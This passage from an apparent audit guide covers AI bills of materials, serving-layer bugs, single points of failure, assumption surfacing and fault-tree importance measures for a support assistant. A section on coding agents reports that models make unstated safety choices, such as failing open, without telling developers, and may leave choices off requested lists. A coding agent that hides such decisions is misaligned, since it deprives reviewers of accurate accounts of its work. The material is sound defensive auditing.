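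CISA's document adds no elements specific to AI and refers readers to separate guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) released in May. That guidance is voluntary and divides the information into seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For the support assistant, it would cover the vendor, the model version, the flow of data between components, the calls to outside services, the existence of an output filter and the datasets used for evaluation. This is a good start on a map, but the guidance has no element for the text of the system prompt, the filter's threshold or human review, although a company could probably record human review under "administrative measures". The group also considered a separate element for how autonomously a system acts but decided against it.

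Two technical formats dominate. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, gained profiles for AI and for datasets in version 3.0 in April 2024. Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom worked on the profiles, explain that the working group considered 103 fields and kept 36. These include a model's type, training, settings, known biases and limitations, and a dataset's origin and preparation. The group kept the set small so that projects could adopt it easily, and it postponed fields for configuration and deployment to version 3.1 because they were hard to capture. The lack of these fields is a serious gap for a dependency audit, because much of what keeps the support assistant safe is configuration.

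SPDX 3.0 has a field for a decision threshold, but it accompanies a reported performance metric, and the live filter may use a different value. The format also cannot explicitly record who took part in testing a system, so it gives an auditor little help with the bottom row of the map, which covers who marked the tests and in what environment.

The other format is CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, which has a variant for machine learning called ML-BOM. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes CycloneDX as extended to include AI-specific components. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, compared version 1.6 with their own schema and found little overlap beyond basic identification. Both accounts can be true, because Nathanson's team was looking for evidence about particular attacks on models, such as tampered weights, and a format can describe a model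 in some detail without having a place for that evidence. The comparison, from October 2025, also found no place in either format for the results of running a model and observing what it does.

Nathanson's team, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, had first tried to rely on a bill of materials alone. Its first version had ten categories, ranging from training data to ethical considerations. Completing it by hand took too much work to do at scale, and many entries rested on statements by the model's publisher that nobody could verify. The team then tried it on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. It concluded that such a list can record what a system contains but not how the ingredients interact to create a weakness, which is also Sculley's point about entanglement.

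Automation may reduce the work. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that in a trial at a large software company, outside data sources could fill in 40% of the SPDX fields for third-party models. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to draft SPDX records from development pipeline logs, but its developers have not yet applied it to real pipelines. Adoption of AI bills of materials remains limited, which *AIBoMGen* attributes to low awareness and a shortage of mature tools. Auditors should still ask for one, though they probably won't get it.

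### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

The serving layer belongs on the map, though it is easy to leave off because customers never deal with it directly. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem is the best public evidence for including it. The company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and sells access through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. In August 2025, three separate bugs in this infrastructure made Claude's answers worse.

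The first was the Sonnet 4 routing fault, which began on 5 August and peaked on 31 August, when it affected 16% of requests. It reached more people than that rate implies. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there. On Google Cloud, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests.

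The second bug came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The third was the compiler bug that an old workaround had been hiding. It sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It could also appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. Neither the second bug nor the third affected customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google.

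None of these bugs involved a new model version, so recording the version is not enough. The map also needs a node for the serving layer and a note of the route the company uses to reach the model.

Anthropic reports worse answers, not safety failures, but a filter may be more exposed to this kind of fault than a chat assistant. A filter that gives a one-word verdict can't recover from a wrong word, as Claude often can in a long answer. If the filter assigns 95% probability to "block" and 5% to "allow", and the software drops the most probable token, the verdict becomes "allow". The support company should check whether its filter works this way.

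Detection was slow as well. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect the jump to a routine load-balancing change made that day. Privacy controls also limited their access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Customers can't expect to diagnose such a fault themselves when the company that runs the servers needed weeks, but they can run a fixed set of test questions through the live service every day and look for changes. Anthropic has since promised to do something similar on its own production systems.

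### Comparing the map with the running system

Everything on the map so far comes from documents and people's descriptions, and either may be out of date. The auditor now has to compare the map with records of what the system does.

The live configuration is the easiest place to begin. The auditor should read the prompts, the model name and the filter's threshold from the running system, not from the company's code repository, and check that the filter is on. Somebody may have changed a setting by hand during an incident and never changed it back.

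Call logs record which services the software contacted while preparing each reply. If they contain 10,000 replies and 9,940 calls to the filter, 60 replies went out unchecked, perhaps because the filter timed out and the software sent them anyway. Even if the totals match, the software could be sending each reply before the filter returns a result, so the auditor should also check the order of events.

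A network trace lists the addresses each machine exchanges data with. Any address that isn't on the map is a missing component or a missing edge, and a trace would probably have exposed the returns team's use of the draft log. But a trace contains only the connections that were used. In the hacking exercises run with Irregular, a trace of an ordinary run might have shown no internet traffic even though the machine had a working internet connection, so a boundary probe is the better check for isolation.

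The audit should also check the model's name. Vendors often offer both names that refer to one fixed version and an alias that they can point at a new version at any time. A company that calls the alias may end up running a different version from the one it tested. It should request the fixed version and log the version listed in each response. This doesn't prevent changes in the serving layer, as Anthropic's bugs demonstrate.

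A company that runs a model itself can also compare a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's file. When Nathanson and colleagues altered a single byte in one of the files of OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-20B model, the check detected the mismatch and blocked the file. The support company can't do the same, because the weights are on its vendor's machines. For ordinary software, CISA suggests tools that analyse the finished program for components missing from its SBOM.

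All of these records cover only what happened while somebody was recording. The support software might switch to a different vendor's model during an outage, and a month of logs without an outage would contain no trace of it. The auditor has to look for such branches in the code and then trigger each one in a test environment. Components that are on the map but never appear in the logs also matter, because each may be an emergency backup or a safeguard that nobody ever connected.

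### Deleting one component at a time

Once the map matches the system, the auditor can search it for single points of failure, components whose failure is enough to cause the harm. The auditor deletes one node at a time and checks whether the safe outcome is still possible.

If the answering model stops withholding notes, M is true and the formula reduces to D = F or S, so the filter can still prevent a disclosure. If the filter fails, F is true and the formula reduces to D = M or S, so the model can still withhold the notes. If the access rule fails, S is true and D is true whatever the model and the filter do, so the access rule is a single point of failure.

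Applying the same test to the rest of the map reveals more single points of failure. If the login service mistakes one customer for another, a correct access rule will still fetch the wrong person's records. The login service is therefore a single point of failure, although it contains no AI and the team that runs the assistant may have no control over it. The administrator who edits the rule is another. Deleting the vendor's model removes both the answering model's restraint and the filter, a shared dependency that deleting each one separately did not reveal.

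"Delete" can mean that a component goes down or that it stays up but starts behaving badly, and the auditor should try both. If the vendor's service goes down, there are no replies and nothing leaks, but if it behaves badly, notes may leak. For the filter, going down may be just as bad as behaving badly, because when the support software gets no verdict, it may send the reply anyway (fail open) instead of holding it (fail closed). Developers often prefer to fail open because customers complain about missing replies, so the auditor should look up this setting and not guess.

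The results also depend on how detailed the auditor's map is. Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, and a map with one node for each would have shown no single point of failure there, since deleting either unit leaves the other. Adding a node for the software that both units ran would have revealed one. It helps to give anything that two components share its own node, whether it is software, a supplier or a person.

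A single point of failure can be reliable. The access rule may be a few lines of well-tested code that has worked for years, while the model may reveal notes every week and the filter usually catches them. The deletion test doesn't account for probabilities, so it can't show which of the two routes is more likely to cause a disclosure.

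## Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

The support assistant's access rule depends on the login service and on the assumption that each account belongs to one person. If a couple shares an account, one of them can read the other's messages even though the rule and the login service both work as designed.

Nobody at the company may ever have thought about an unwritten assumption. An auditor can look for such assumptions in plans, interviews and code, and should use several methods because each one misses assumptions that another would catch.

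### Drawing assumptions out of a plan

Dewar and his colleagues looked at what an organisation planned to do and asked what the world would have to be like for that to be the right choice. Ideally, a plan would contain sentences of the form "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that", but planners rarely write them, so the reader has to infer the assumption from the planned action.

Suppose the support company's launch plan has staff read 50 randomly chosen conversations a day to check whether the assistant has disclosed staff notes. If the assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day and discloses notes in one of them, the reviewers, who read 1% of conversations, would find a disclosure about once every 100 days. The company must be assuming either that disclosures are common enough to turn up in the daily sample, which would be alarming, or that something else will catch the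 rare ones.

Dewar's team found choices more revealing than statements about quality. An army that plans to stress offensive operations could have stressed defence, so it presumably has a reason for its choice. A promise to produce the best soldiers reveals very little, because no army would aim for the worst. For the same reason, "Our assistant will be safe and helpful" is useless to an auditor, who would do better to ask why the filter runs on the same vendor's model as the assistant.

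Some assumptions aren't written anywhere in the plan. To find these, the team collected evidence of how heavily the plan relied on something, what would go wrong without it, and whether the planners had discussed what to do if it was unavailable. If the support company's plan relies on the output filter throughout but has no instructions for when the filter is down, the planners are assuming it will always be up.

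Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), an unsigned summary of Dewar's later book, recommends searching a plan for the words "will" and "must". This takes minutes and may be a way to start. It would find "staff will check the links", but it can't find an assumption that nobody wrote down.

Dewar's team also talked to the people who had written the Army's concept, and recommended listening to what people say in meetings. Iley and Bil describe a risk-management method, ATOM, that includes a discussion among everyone with a stake in the project. The group goes through a breakdown of the work and lists the assumptions behind each part, then asks whether each one could be false and whether that would affect the project. People in a meeting often follow whoever speaks first, so it is probably better if they write their own lists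 beforehand. The auditor should also talk to some of them in private, because staff may know, for example, that the reviewers have no time to read long conversations, but not want to say so in front of their manager.

Once planners have a list, Dewar suggests showing it to an outsider with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. He reports that people find some of the most critical assumptions this way, perhaps because it is easier to notice what is missing from a list than to write one from scratch. He also warns that planning creates new assumptions. If the support company adds human review because its filter is weak, it now assumes that reviewers are available at night.

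Dewar, who developed the method, says it typically finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking about it. This is Dewar's own account of his successes, and he concedes that the number of surprises the method has prevented is hard to measure directly.

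### Negating each premise

The auditor can then test each assumption on paper by supposing the opposite. The University of Udine's *Assumption Surfacing* describes a short exercise for this. The auditor picks a choice somebody has made, asks why it seemed best, lists the assumptions behind it and writes a counter-assumption beside each one. The auditor deletes a pair if the choice would be much the same whichever of the two were true.

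For example, the support company chose to test its filter on 500 old conversations. One assumption behind this choice is that customers will write to the assistant much as they wrote to human staff. The counter-assumption is that they will write differently, perhaps because some will try to trick it. If so, the test could badly overstate how well the filter works, so this pair stays on the list. Another assumption is that the old conversations came from the company's website, not its app. If both use the same text box, the auditor can delete this assumption and its counter-assumption.

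The counter-assumption can, and often should, be stronger than a strict negation. The strict negation of "the filter catches 99% of disclosures" is true if the filter catches 98.9%, which would hardly matter. "The filter catches half of them" is a better counter-assumption because it makes the auditor consider what else would stop the rest.

### What each controller must believe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller's picture of that process is called its process model. A wrong process model can cause an accident even if no component has broken.

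The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls each process. For every control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe for the controller to omit it, take it when it isn't called for, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The analyst then works out what could cause each unsafe case. To find assumptions, the auditor can ask what the controller must believe for the action to be safe, and what feedback supports that belief. A program's "belief" is whatever its inputs and code represent as true.

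One control action in the support assistant is the filter blocking a reply.

| Unsafe case | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The filter does not block a reply that it should | The support software shortens long drafts before checking them, and the notes are in the missing part | The filter receives the whole draft |
| The filter blocks a reply that it shouldn't | A customer never gets a warning that somebody has taken over their account | Blocking a reply does no harm |
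| The filter blocks too late | The software displays each word as the model writes it | Nothing reaches the screen before the verdict |
| The filter stops too soon | The software checks only the first ten replies in a conversation | The filter checks every reply |

The same questions apply to people. Suppose an engineer can switch off the filter during an outage to restore replies. If she thinks this is safe, she is assuming that the model will withhold staff notes without the filter and that somebody will switch the filter back on. If her dashboard shows response times but not disclosures, she will soon see whether the outage is over but not whether notes are leaking.

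STPA takes time, since checking six controllers with five actions each against its four types of unsafe control action gives 120 combinations, although many need only a glance. It also relies on the diagram. If the auditor doesn't know that the returns team reuses the drafts, that team won't be on the diagram, and nobody will ask what it believes about the drafts.

### Comparing what each side expects

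Assumptions about another organisation are hard for one side to find alone. In an interface comparison, each party writes down what it guarantees and what it expects the other to guarantee. The parties write their lists separately because people who have read the other side's list may decide they meant the same thing all along. They then match each expectation on one list with a guarantee on the other.

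An invented comparison between the support company and its vendor might begin like this.

| Subject | The company expects | The vendor guarantees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model won't change without warning | Fixed versions won't change, but aliases may | Conflict if the company uses an alias |
| Overload | The filter will hold a reply it can't check | The service will return an error message | Nobody has decided what happens to the reply |
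| Customer data | The vendor will delete the text at once | The vendor will delete it after 30 days | Conflict |
| Languages | Nothing listed | Refusals work as tested in English | The company must test other languages |

Such a comparison might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access. Anthropic's list of expectations should have included "The test machines are offline", and Irregular would then have had to either guarantee it or explain why it couldn't.

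Software libraries can have the same problem. *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions* (Yang, Liang and Ma, 2024) describes a case in which people assumed that version 2.2.2 of Keras, a library for building neural networks, would work with version 1.3 of TensorFlow, the software it runs on. Systems that combined the two failed because the new Keras called a TensorFlow function in a way that only version 1.5 or later accepted.

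An interface comparison can't reveal a mistake that both sides share. If the company and the vendor both wrongly believe that customers never paste other people's personal details into a question, their lists will match. Large vendors may also refuse to take part. If they do, the auditor can compare the company's expectations with the vendor's contract and published documentation.

### Traces in code and configuration

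People forget their assumptions or leave the organisation, but code, settings and change records often contain traces of their decisions. An auditor can look for these traces without knowing in advance what the assumption was.

- **Disabled checks.** An engineer may have switched off a test because it kept failing after a model update. The auditor should ask what the test protected against and what does that job now. If the answer is "the new model doesn't do that any more", this is an assumption about the model.
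- **Unexplained constants.** The support software might send the filter only the first 4,000 characters of each draft. Perhaps no reply was longer than that when somebody chose the number.
- **Thresholds without a reason.** If the filter blocks drafts that score above 0.8, the auditor should ask why it isn't 0.7 and which conversations the company used to choose it.
- **Missing design records.** The company may have written several pages on why it chose its database and nothing on why the filter uses the same vendor's model. Possibly nobody considered an alternative.

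The version history usually shows who made a change and when, so the auditor can ask that person. If they have left, the auditor can change the value in a test environment and see what happens.

Comments in code are another source. *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2021) quotes a TensorFlow comment that begins "Looks like there is an assumption that weight has only one user". The developer had not verified the assumption and went on to ask for a check. A comment in another framework, PaddlePaddle, is a good model for recording a threshold. It explains that random outputs would be about 33% accurate, so the test requires more than 50%. A later reader can tell when that reasoning no longer applies, for example if the number of possible answers changes. The paper also mentions UACFinder, a tool that searches software designs for constants and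 frequently read variables because these may carry assumptions that nobody specified.

### Assumptions in deep-learning frameworks

The comments came from a study of nine deep-learning frameworks, the libraries developers use to build and train neural networks. The researchers searched the source-code comments for "assume", "assumption" and related words. They got 4,610 results and kept 3,084 after discarding variable names, vague remarks and other false hits. Two researchers made the selections independently and agreed almost perfectly.

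The 3,084 assumptions were in 1,775 of the frameworks' 49,844 files, or 3.6%. TensorFlow had 1,460 and Keras had eight, but TensorFlow has about 120 times as many lines of code, so the difference doesn't mean that Keras's developers were less careful. About a quarter of the assumptions were exact copies of others in the sample. Copies are risky because a developer who corrects one may not know about the rest. The researchers also found pairs that differed by a single word, which an exact search would miss.

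Yang and colleagues classified most of the assumptions as valid, but "valid" meant only that the developer's comment gave no sign that the assumption was invalid, conditional or uncertain. An auditor would have to call most of these assumptions unverified.

One of TensorFlow's assumptions was that it could copy any data between devices, such as from a main processor to a graphics chip. This was false for some types of data, and users who didn't know about the assumption ran into failures. One of the resulting bug reports took more than nine months to close and involved 17 people. Another was still open after more than 17 months.

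The study can't be used to estimate how many assumptions go unrecorded, because the researchers found only those that somebody had written down and labelled. It does show that even explicit assumptions are hard to track, since they are spread thinly over thousands of files. The findings may not carry over to an application such as the support assistant, where more of the important assumptions are probably in prompts, settings and contracts.

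### Choices that coding models don't report

If a language model wrote the code, there may be no person to ask about its assumptions. When a developer's request leaves something open, the model has to choose, and it often doesn't mention the choice. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of code written by language models. Every task contained at least two assumptions, and on average 3.8, that the prompt had not specified and that a developer could find only by inspecting the code. The paper sorted such assumptions into six categories: input validation, data format, error policy, persistence, performance and security.

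Suppose a developer at the support company asks a coding agent, a model that writes and runs code largely on its own, to connect the filter to the support software. The request doesn't specify what should happen if the filter takes too long, so the agent writes code that waits three seconds and then sends the reply anyway, which makes the filter fail open. The code works in every test in which the filter answers promptly, and the developer approves it without knowing that it contains a safety decision.

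The researchers' benchmark is evidence that these omissions happen readily, but it isn't a survey of how companies use coding agents. An agent that can ask questions or read a company's design rules might make fewer unreported choices, and one that builds a whole application will make many more choices.

*AssumptionMiner* proposes having the model produce a formal list of its assumptions along with the code. This seems sensible, since listed choices are much easier to review, but a model may leave a choice off the list for the same reason that it didn't mention it before. An auditor could also ask two agents to write the same module from the same request and compare how the versions behave. If one version sends the reply after a timeout and the other holds it, the request left that decision open.

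### Language models as assumption finders

Language models may also be able to find assumptions that people have missed. CoDefeater (2024) used language models to suggest defeaters, specific reasons why a safety argument may be wrong. Later work has tried models on individual sentences, requirements and videos, and the evidence for each use is quite different.

Yang and colleagues took more than 15,000 sentences from discussions and records of changes in TensorFlow and Keras. A third stated an assumption outright, a third might have contained one and a third did neither. They measured how well different models sorted the sentences using the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. ALBERT, a small model they trained for the task, scored 0.96. Among the general-purpose models, which had no extra training,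 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.89 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.62. GPT-3.5 sometimes justified its answer by pointing to the word "assumes" in a sentence that didn't contain it.

The researchers advised against using general-purpose models for this task, but the models they tested are now several generations old, so the advice is probably out of date. A bigger limitation is that they deliberately left out implicit assumptions, which they considered much harder to identify. The balanced sample also makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. The two projects contain more than a million sentences, and only about 5,000 state an assumption outright. If a model caught 96% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would produce 4,800 correct flags and almost 20,000 false ones.

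*HiddenLens* (2026) presents a system that combines an older type of language model with a newer one to detect unstated assumptions in software requirements, classify them, ask questions about them and help resolve them. It also presents a collection of 312 requirements in which people marked 847 unstated assumptions, or about 2.7 per requirement. Researchers can use the collection to measure what share of the marked assumptions a tool finds, but not to identify the assumptions that the annotators missed, which are the ones an auditor worries about.

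*Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems* (Marron and Harel, 2026) describes a method in which engineers and language models watch videos of other systems, such as delivery drones or weeding robots, and criticise them. They then compare their criticisms and ask which ones also apply to the system they are building. People may feel freer to criticise somebody else's machine, and a video can show interactions that are not in any specification.

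In one example, a model watching an industrial robot generated the question of whether the robot checked that a valve had closed or only made the movements to close it. The same question applies to the support assistant if the company lets it cancel orders. Does the software confirm that an order has been cancelled before the assistant tells the customer so?

Marron and Harel tried this with ChatGPT 6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The models typically raised 10 to 20 points per video, all of which Marron and Harel judged relevant. Some were points that people had not noticed at first, and people sometimes noticed things that the models had missed. This was only a demonstration. Marron and Harel did not measure what share of the hidden dependencies the people or models found, or whether the points improved a real project, and they leave that evaluation for later. They also report that the models raised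 additional points when they reviewed a video again with a set of written guidelines. This is weak evidence for the guidelines because the second request asked only for new or refined points, and a second review without the guidelines might have produced some too.

For now, an auditor can reasonably use a language model as one more reviewer. The auditor should give it the plan, the code and the settings, but not the existing list of assumptions, and ask it to list the assumptions it finds and the line or decision each one comes from. A person can then discard the points that make no sense. This takes so little effort that it is worth trying even without good measurements of how well it works. However, the auditor should not treat a short list from the model as evidence that few assumptions remain.

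### Estimating how many assumptions remain

Dewar and his colleagues concluded that planners can't know when they have found every assumption. But two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many they have missed, using a method called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

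Suppose one reviewer finds 20 assumptions and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If she is equally good at finding the others, her 15 are about half of the total, so the total is about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different assumptions, so about five remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. Chapman's standard correction for small samples gives (21 × 16 / 11) − 1, or about 29.5, with a standard error of about 3.4. The true total could plausibly be anything from the 25 already found to about 36. The result also depends on which entries count as matches. If two of the ten matches turn out to be different assumptions with similar wording, the overlap is eight and the simple estimate rises to 37.5.

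More seriously, the method assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent. Reviewers who think alike tend to find the same things, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If they had 14 assumptions in common instead of 10, the formula would give a total of about 21. They would have found 21 between them, so they would conclude that nothing was left, even if the true total were still 30.

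Even an overlap of 10 may be misleading. Suppose there are 60 assumptions, 30 that are fairly easy to spot and 30 that neither reviewer would ever notice. The first reviewer finds 20 of the easy ones and the second finds 15. If they search independently, they will have about 10 in common. The formula again gives a total of 30, although 35 assumptions remain unfound. No calculation based on these two lists can detect the 30 hard ones, because neither reviewer could have found them.

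Two engineers from the same team are therefore a poor choice, and two runs of the same language model are probably worse. An engineer and somebody who answers customers' complaints would be better. So would a person and a model, since Marron and Harel found that each identified things the other did not. Both reviewers need access to the same material. If one had only the code and the other only the contracts, their findings would overlap little because they had looked in different places, and the estimate would be too high.

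## Ranking components by how much depends on them

Once two reviewers have combined their lists, the auditor of the support assistant may have 25 assumptions but time to test only five. The deletion test finds the single points of failure but doesn't measure how likely each one is to fail. Nuclear engineers have had the same problem with valves and pumps for decades, and an auditor can borrow most of their method.

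### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree diagrams the ways one unwanted event, called the top event, can happen. Working down from the top event, the analyst connects each event to its causes with a gate. An AND gate means all the causes must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The tree ends in basic events, which the analyst doesn't break down further. The formula for a disclosure by the support assistant, D = (M and F) or S, is a fault tree written on one line. D is the top event, and the basic events are M (the model reveals staff notes), F (the filter misses them) and S (the store's access rule is wrong).

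Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) stress in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a guide for NASA, that a fault tree contains only the faults that lead to its top event and that the analyst considers realistic. Each event either happens or doesn't, so if the model's output hints that staff suspect a customer of fraud but doesn't quote the note, the auditor has to decide whether that counts as M.

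A cut set is any combination of basic events that produces the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. The support assistant has two minimal cut sets, {M, F} and {S}. {M, S} is also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because S is enough without M. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the "smallest combination of component failures" that causes the system to fail. This common definition is slightly misleading, since {M, F} is minimal even though it is larger than {S}.

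The list of cut sets is useful even without probabilities. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure. If all the members of a cut set are the same kind of part, such as three identical valves, one manufacturing defect could disable them all. Analysts can also use the list to check the tree, as taught in a 2026 tutorial from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute. If {F} appeared by itself on the support assistant's list, either the auditor had drawn the tree wrongly or the model wasn't withholding anything.

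If the failures are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities. Adding the probabilities of all the cut sets then gives the approximate probability of the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend a more accurate calculation if the total exceeds 0.1, because the simple sum counts some cases twice.

### Three measures of importance

Suppose a customer presses the assistant for information it should withhold. In such a conversation, the model reveals staff notes with probability q_M = 0.1, the filter misses them with probability q_F = 0.05, and the access rule is wrong with probability q_S = 0.001. These numbers are invented. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, which is doubtful for M and F because both run on the same vendor's model. The probability of a disclosure is

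P(D) = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0060

or about six disclosures in every 1,000 such conversations.

An importance measure is a number for how much a component matters to this total. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined such measures to evaluate a reactor's containment and safety functions. Three are particularly useful for an audit:

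- **Birnbaum importance** = P(D if the component has failed) − P(D if it works)
- **Fussell–Vesely importance** = P(cut sets that include the component) / P(D)
- **Risk achievement worth (RAW)** = P(D if the component has failed) / P(D)

Birnbaum importance is the difference in the system's risk between when a component has failed and when it is working. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the present risk that involves the component failing. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is how many times higher the risk would be if the component had already failed.

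If the filter has failed, P(D) rises to about 0.101, because the model reveals notes in a tenth of conversations and nothing blocks them. If the filter never fails, P(D) is 0.001, which comes from the access rule. The filter's Birnbaum importance is the difference between these, about 0.10, and its RAW is 0.101 / 0.0060, or about 17.

| Component | Probability of failure | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | RAW |
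|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model (M) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 83% | 8.5 |
| Output filter (F) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 83% | 17 |
| Access rule (S) | 0.001 | 0.995 | 17% | 167 |

The Fussell–Vesely shares add up to more than 100% because M and F belong to the same cut set, so the same disclosures count towards both.

The measures rank the access rule differently, and they suit different decisions. The rule accounts for only a sixth of the present risk, but its failure would multiply the risk by 167. To reduce disclosures from their present level, the company should improve the model or the filter. Halving the model's failure rate would reduce the total from 0.0060 to 0.0035, while a perfect access rule would reduce it only to 0.0050. An audit, however, is mostly meant to find the component that would do the most harm if the company were wrong about it, which here is the access rule. RAW and Birnbaum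 importance are therefore the better guides for an audit.

Birnbaum importance also measures how much the load on one component depends on its neighbours. The filter's importance is roughly the model's failure rate, and the model's importance is roughly the filter's failure rate. If the vendor releases a model that reveals notes half as often, the filter's importance halves even though the filter hasn't changed.

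### Screening thresholds in US nuclear practice

American nuclear plants use importance measures to decide which components need special treatment, such as stricter testing. In its draft guideline NEI 00-04 (2005), the Nuclear Energy Institute, or NEI, the industry's trade association, treats a component as a candidate for "safety-significant" if it meets any one of three criteria:

- its Fussell–Vesely importance, summed over the ways it can fail, exceeds 0.005;
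- its RAW exceeds 2;
- the RAW of a common-cause failure that includes it exceeds 20.

The risk in these calculations is the frequency of damage to the reactor core or of a large early release of radioactive material.

NEI's example is one of three identical valves. The valve's own RAW is 1.7, below the threshold, because the other two can do its job. But if all three fail to open for a shared reason, the risk is 54 times higher, so all three qualify. The valve also qualifies through its Fussell–Vesely importance, which is about 0.011. An auditor who calculated only each valve's individual RAW would have missed the valve.

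All three parts of the support assistant easily pass the thresholds for Fussell–Vesely importance and RAW. The thresholds are designed to shorten a very long list, and a small AI system may have no components below them. They are more useful to an auditor for discarding minor items, such as a filter's backup word list, than for ranking the important ones.

It isn't clear why the thresholds have these values. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls deciding what is important "somewhat arbitrary". It notes that some applications put a component in the high category if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its RAW exceeds 2, or if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeds 0.1 or its RAW exceeds 100. Under those rules, an emergency pump with a Fussell–Vesely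 importance of 0.001 and a RAW of 50 would not be in the high category, but it would be a candidate under NEI's. The committee says that nobody knows how the choice of threshold relates to the risk of core damage.

The committee also warns that components that are individually unimportant may be important as a group, and that an incomplete risk model distorts every measure. It therefore wants an expert panel to make the final decision with these limitations in mind. NEI's process also ends with a panel, and a component that falls below every threshold must still go through sensitivity studies, in which analysts change the inputs to see whether the original inputs hid its importance.

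*SSC risk significance in risk-informed, performance-based licensing of non-LWRs* (Lin, 2024) describes a criterion for newer reactor designs that doesn't depend on the plant's present risk. A component is significant if the plant would exceed a fixed target for the frequency and consequences of accidents without it. With a ratio such as RAW, a component looks less important when the rest of the system gets worse, and a fixed target avoids this.

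### Combining load and doubt

The value q_S = 0.001 is how often the access rule fails if it is set up correctly, but nobody at the support company has checked that it is. An administrator may have copied the rule from a test system where every user could read everything.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule is simply wrong, so that it fails in every conversation. The probability that it fails in the next one is then

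q_S = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

and the total risk rises from 0.0060 to about 0.105, some 18 times higher. Nothing about the system has changed. The earlier figure was low only because it took the access rule for granted.

The new total, 0.105, is an average of two cases. In 1,000 conversations there would be about six disclosures if the rule is right, and 1,000 if it is wrong. The company is already in one case or the other, so it shouldn't expect a leak in every tenth conversation. It can easily find out which case it is in, because if the rule is completely wrong, the first attempt to fetch another customer's record will succeed.

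The same calculation works for any component. If *d* is the probability that the component doesn't work at all, then

risk including doubt = P(D) + *d* × [P(D if the component has failed) − P(D)]

The expression in square brackets is the component's load, and *d* is the doubt about it. Their product is the risk that the original total left out, so it is a sensible basis for deciding what to check. Dewar also ranks the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and his 2002 book includes a chart of assumptions by importance and uncertainty.

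The table below applies the formula to the support assistant, using invented values for the doubts. It also includes the login service, another single point of failure, which is assumed never to fail if it works as described.

| Component | Load | Doubt | Reason for the doubt | Load × doubt | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access rule | 0.99 | 10% | Nobody has tried to fetch another customer's record | 0.099 | 1 |
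| Output filter | 0.095 | 20% | The company changed the filter's prompt after the last test | 0.019 | 2 |
| Answering model | 0.045 | 5% | The company tested this version, but only in English | 0.002 | 3 |
| Login service | 0.99 | 0.01% | Every department uses it, and security staff test it monthly | 0.0001 | 4 |

Ranking by load alone would tie the login service for first, and the auditor might spend a week confirming what the security staff already know. Ranking by doubt alone would put the filter first. The doubts are guesses, but rough guesses are enough for this ranking. The access rule stays first unless the chance that it is wrong is below about 2%, and that much confidence would be hard to justify for a rule nobody has tested.

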